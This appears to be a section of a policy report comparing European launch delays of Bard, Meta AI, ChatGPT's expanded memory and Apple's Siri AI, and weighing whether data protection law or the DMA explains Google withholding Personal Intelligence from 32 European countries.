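| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Regulators' concerns about AI training | No training on EU users' data, no image generation |
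| ChatGPT's expanded memory | 10 April 2025 | By early June 2025 | Under 2 months | None in the announcement | Users see a prompt before it starts |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | 14 September 2026 | Still withheld in November 2026 | 2 months by mid-November | The DMA, according to Apple | Not yet released |

### Bard and Meta AI

Google released Bard in March 2023. By June, it was available in 180 countries, including the UK but no EU members, according to *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again* (Brinkmann, 2023). *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (The Irish Times, 2023) gives the Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) account of the delay. Google told the DPC in May that it planned to launch in the EU in June. The DPC replied with detailed questions, and Google paused the launch.

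In the week Google planned to launch Bard in the EU, Graham Doyle, deputy commissioner of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), told reporters that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. Google launched Bard there a month later, after making its use of data more transparent and changing its user controls. People could also refuse to let Google review their conversations, a choice that people who connected Gmail to Personal Intelligence did not have in April 2026.

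Bard launched in the EU before the DPC had resolved every issue. RTÉ reported that Google agreed to carry out a review and report to the DPC after Bard had been running there for three months. The delay before the launch shows that a regulator's questions can hold up a product without a formal ban.

Meta AI took much longer to reach Europe. Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025) dates its release to September 2023 in the US, June 2024 in India and October 2024 in the UK. Meta planned to expand in Europe in summer 2024 but stopped, citing unpredictable regulation.

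The dispute was mainly about training. In June 2024, Meta halted a plan to train its models on Europeans' personal data after the DPC raised concerns. The DPC said the decision "followed intensive engagement", according to DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*. Thurrott's *Meta AI is Coming to the EU With Some Limitations* also attributes the assistant's delay to talks with regulators about Meta's training practices. In November 2024, Meta tried a limited version of the assistant on its smart glasses in France, Italy, Ireland and Spain. The version it launched in the EU in March 2025 was not trained on EU users' data and could not generate or edit images.

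Less than four weeks after the assistant's EU launch, Meta said it would start training on public posts and comments by adult European users after all, as Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) reported. Meta had released the assistant first, separately from the disputed training. Google could do the same with Personal Intelligence, and the training opt-out it announced in November may make that easier.

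### ChatGPT's expanded memory

Before 2025, ChatGPT could save particular facts about a user. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI also let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), an OpenAI post since updated several times, describes the new material as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". Like Personal Intelligence, the feature draws conclusions from years of stored data that the user may have forgotten. OpenAI had also said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, much as Google later did with Gemini.

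OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT's ability to reference past conversations only to subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the feature would not be available in the EEA, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, according to DailyAI's *ChatGPT now remembers everything you've ever told it* (2025). A user in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted the same list from the company's help page. Google left the same 32 countries out of Personal Intelligence a year later.

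Altman's post did not give a reason. The joke about Liechtenstein suggests that the obstacle was legal. OpenAI's later European release suggests that the issue was consent. On 3 June, OpenAI began giving free users a lighter version. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland would see a prompt before activating the feature, while elsewhere it would turn on automatically for anyone who already used memory. Europeans therefore waited about two months at most, and European subscribers may have had access before June.

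The DMA cannot explain this delay because the Commission had not designated any of OpenAI's services. A company can therefore leave out exactly these 32 countries for a reason unrelated to the DMA.

ChatGPT's memory is even closer to Gemini's Memories setting, since both use only what people have told the assistant. Google took eight and a half months to bring the broader version of Memories to the UK, while OpenAI took less than two months for a very similar feature. The law was largely the same for both companies, so the difference probably reflects how much each wanted to launch, how much work its product needed or how much legal risk it would accept. A prompt like OpenAI's would help less with Personal Intelligence, because it would not cover the other people who appear in a user's inbox.

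### Siri AI and the DMA

On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that uses Google's Gemini technology, and said that EU users would not get it on iPhones or iPads. The public release elsewhere was set for 14 September (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and control of other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. A rival could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user watching. Apple pointed to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features safely.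 The Commission refused Apple's offer to introduce this over 18 months while Siri AI was already available in the EU.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he called the 18-month plan a request for an exemption. He said that during that time no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He compared the Commission to a police officer who cannot excuse a driver from the speed limit. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him at greater length, including his statement that Apple had failed to develop a way of opening its system that met EU privacy and security standards.

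Apple and the Commission were describing the same proposal, in which Apple would launch first and give rivals equal access later. The Commission wanted equal access from the start. The DMA allowed Siri AI, but on a condition that Apple would not or could not meet at launch. The delay was therefore both a result of the DMA and Apple's choice.

Pixel Envy found neither side's privacy argument convincing. It noted that Apple was still releasing Siri AI in the EU on Macs, where outside apps already have much more freedom. The Commission's demand for equal access from the first day also seems less absolute given its July decision on Android, which gave Google until August 2027 to open most of the features concerned. However, Gemini's features were already on the market, while Apple was asking to launch a new product before opening it to rivals.

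The exception for Macs is also evidence about Personal Intelligence. Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset do not fall under the same gatekeeper requirements as iPhones and iPads (Mayo, 2026, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*). The woman in Lyon could therefore use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone. Apple also withheld it from the Apple Watch, but only because the watch version needs an iPhone with Siri AI.

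Data protection law makes no such distinction between devices. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI builds an index of all a user's communications and data so it can find things when asked. If the Mac version works the same way, Apple was offering Europeans an assistant that searches their private messages, which is close to what Google withheld. Apple evidently thought the GDPR allowed this.

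Apple says it processes the data on the device or in a protected cloud system. Google retrieves data from its own servers and can train its models on summaries and excerpts. If data protection law kept Personal Intelligence out of Europe, the problem may be more what Google does with an email after finding it than the search itself. This is only an inference, because Apple may have accepted a legal risk that Google would not.

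Relations between Apple and the Commission improved over the summer. The Standard's *EU says it held constructive talks with Apple CEO Cook* describes a call in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed "topics of common interest" with Tim Cook. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026), Apple said in October that it was "working constructively with the EU" but would not sell its new HomeView device there because the device depends on Siri AI. On 2 November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) cited a journalist who had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than Apple's official wording. mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would reach the EU in spring 2027. By 13 November, Apple had announced more languages for Siri AI but no EU release for phones.

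### Which countries each company left out

The list of countries excluded from Personal Intelligence is not reliable evidence of whether privacy law or the DMA caused the exclusion. In the earlier cases, the two produced different lists, but not consistently.

| Product | EU | Norway and Iceland | Switzerland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Delayed | Unclear | Unclear | Available before the EU |
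| Meta AI | Delayed | Delayed | Unclear | Delayed, but 5 months ahead of the EU |
| ChatGPT's expanded memory | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |
| Siri AI | Delayed on iPhone, iPad and Watch | Not listed as affected | Not listed as affected | Not listed as affected |
| Personal Intelligence | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The limits of the Siri AI delay closely match the scope of the DMA. Apple named only the 27 EU states, and there it withheld the assistant only from the devices covered by its DMA duties and from the watch that depends on one of them. Google withheld Personal Intelligence in 32 European countries and on every device, including iPhones and ordinary web browsers. The range of devices fits the DMA's consent rule for combining data, which applies on any device, but the list of countries doesn't fit the DMA because it extends beyond the EU.

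Even Apple does not always follow the EU's borders. MacRumors notes that another iPhone feature, Tap to Share, is missing from the whole EEA.

Delays caused by privacy concerns have not all covered the same countries. The UK had nearly the same data protection law as the EU in 2023, yet Google offered Bard there while holding it back from the EU. On 15 June 2023, two days after news of the Irish objections broke, the British regulator, the ICO (2023), wrote to Google asking for copies of any impact assessments for Bard and the model behind it. Bard was already available in the UK, so this did not delay it. The similarity of the two laws therefore does not by itself explain the UK's exclusion from Personal Intelligence. Google either saw a greater risk in this feature or had become more cautious.

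Meta AI's European launch in March 2025 covered more countries than Google excluded from Personal Intelligence. *All eyes on Facebook as Meta AI launches in Europe* (Walsh, 2025) counts the 27 EU states and 14 other European countries, including Serbia. *Meta AI finally comes to Europe after a year-long delay* (Business Today, 2025) also gives a total of 41 and names Iceland and Norway. Walsh's count includes Britain, which had gained access the previous October, so some of the 41 countries may not have been waiting. But Serbia's inclusion suggests that Meta had held the assistant back from parts of Europe where the GDPR does not apply. Google did not list Serbia as an exception to Personal Intelligence.

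Fortune noted that Google launched Bard in Brazil on the same day as in the EU. Brazil's GDPR-like law may have contributed to its wait in 2023, but the law did not lead Google to exclude the country from Personal Intelligence in April 2026.

Personal Intelligence most resembles ChatGPT's memory in what it does and in which European countries were left out. The similarity supports a privacy explanation more than one based on the DMA. But OpenAI did not exclude Nigeria, so the comparison does not explain every country on Google's list.

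### How long the delays lasted

By 5 December 2026, Europeans had waited almost 11 months for Personal Intelligence, longer than they waited for Bard or ChatGPT's expanded memory but less than the 18 months they waited for Meta AI.

Regulators caused only part of these delays. Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, so the DPC's questions account for only about one of the four months. Meta had planned its European expansion for the summer of 2024, so about nine months of its 18-month delay came after the original date. Google has never published a planned European date for Personal Intelligence, so any delay a regulator caused cannot be distinguished from an ordinary staged release.

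The companies' explanations also call for caution. Meta complained of a "complex regulatory system" when it finally launched in the EU, and Apple was trying to change how the Commission applied the DMA. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple used the assistant's absence to put pressure on Brussels. mobiFlip called the DMA a pretext and suspected that Siri AI was unfinished, since many languages were missing. It also argued that Apple could have offered a version without certain extras.

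DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple had earlier blamed the DMA for delaying Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection between the DMA and that delay unclear. Regulators also have reasons to favor their own accounts of the delays. The DPC could present Bard's changes as proof that its questions had worked, and the Commission wanted to show that the DMA does not deprive Europeans of new products.

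Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and only one involves Google. They are also better documented than most because someone spoke publicly about them. Companies have little reason to announce that they delayed a product for lack of staff or interest, so law is probably a less common cause than well-documented cases suggest.

The earlier delays also do not indicate when Personal Intelligence might reach Europe. Bard launched there after Google answered a regulator's questions, and Meta AI launched there after Meta removed the disputed data. Google has not said what, if anything, it needs to change for Personal Intelligence.
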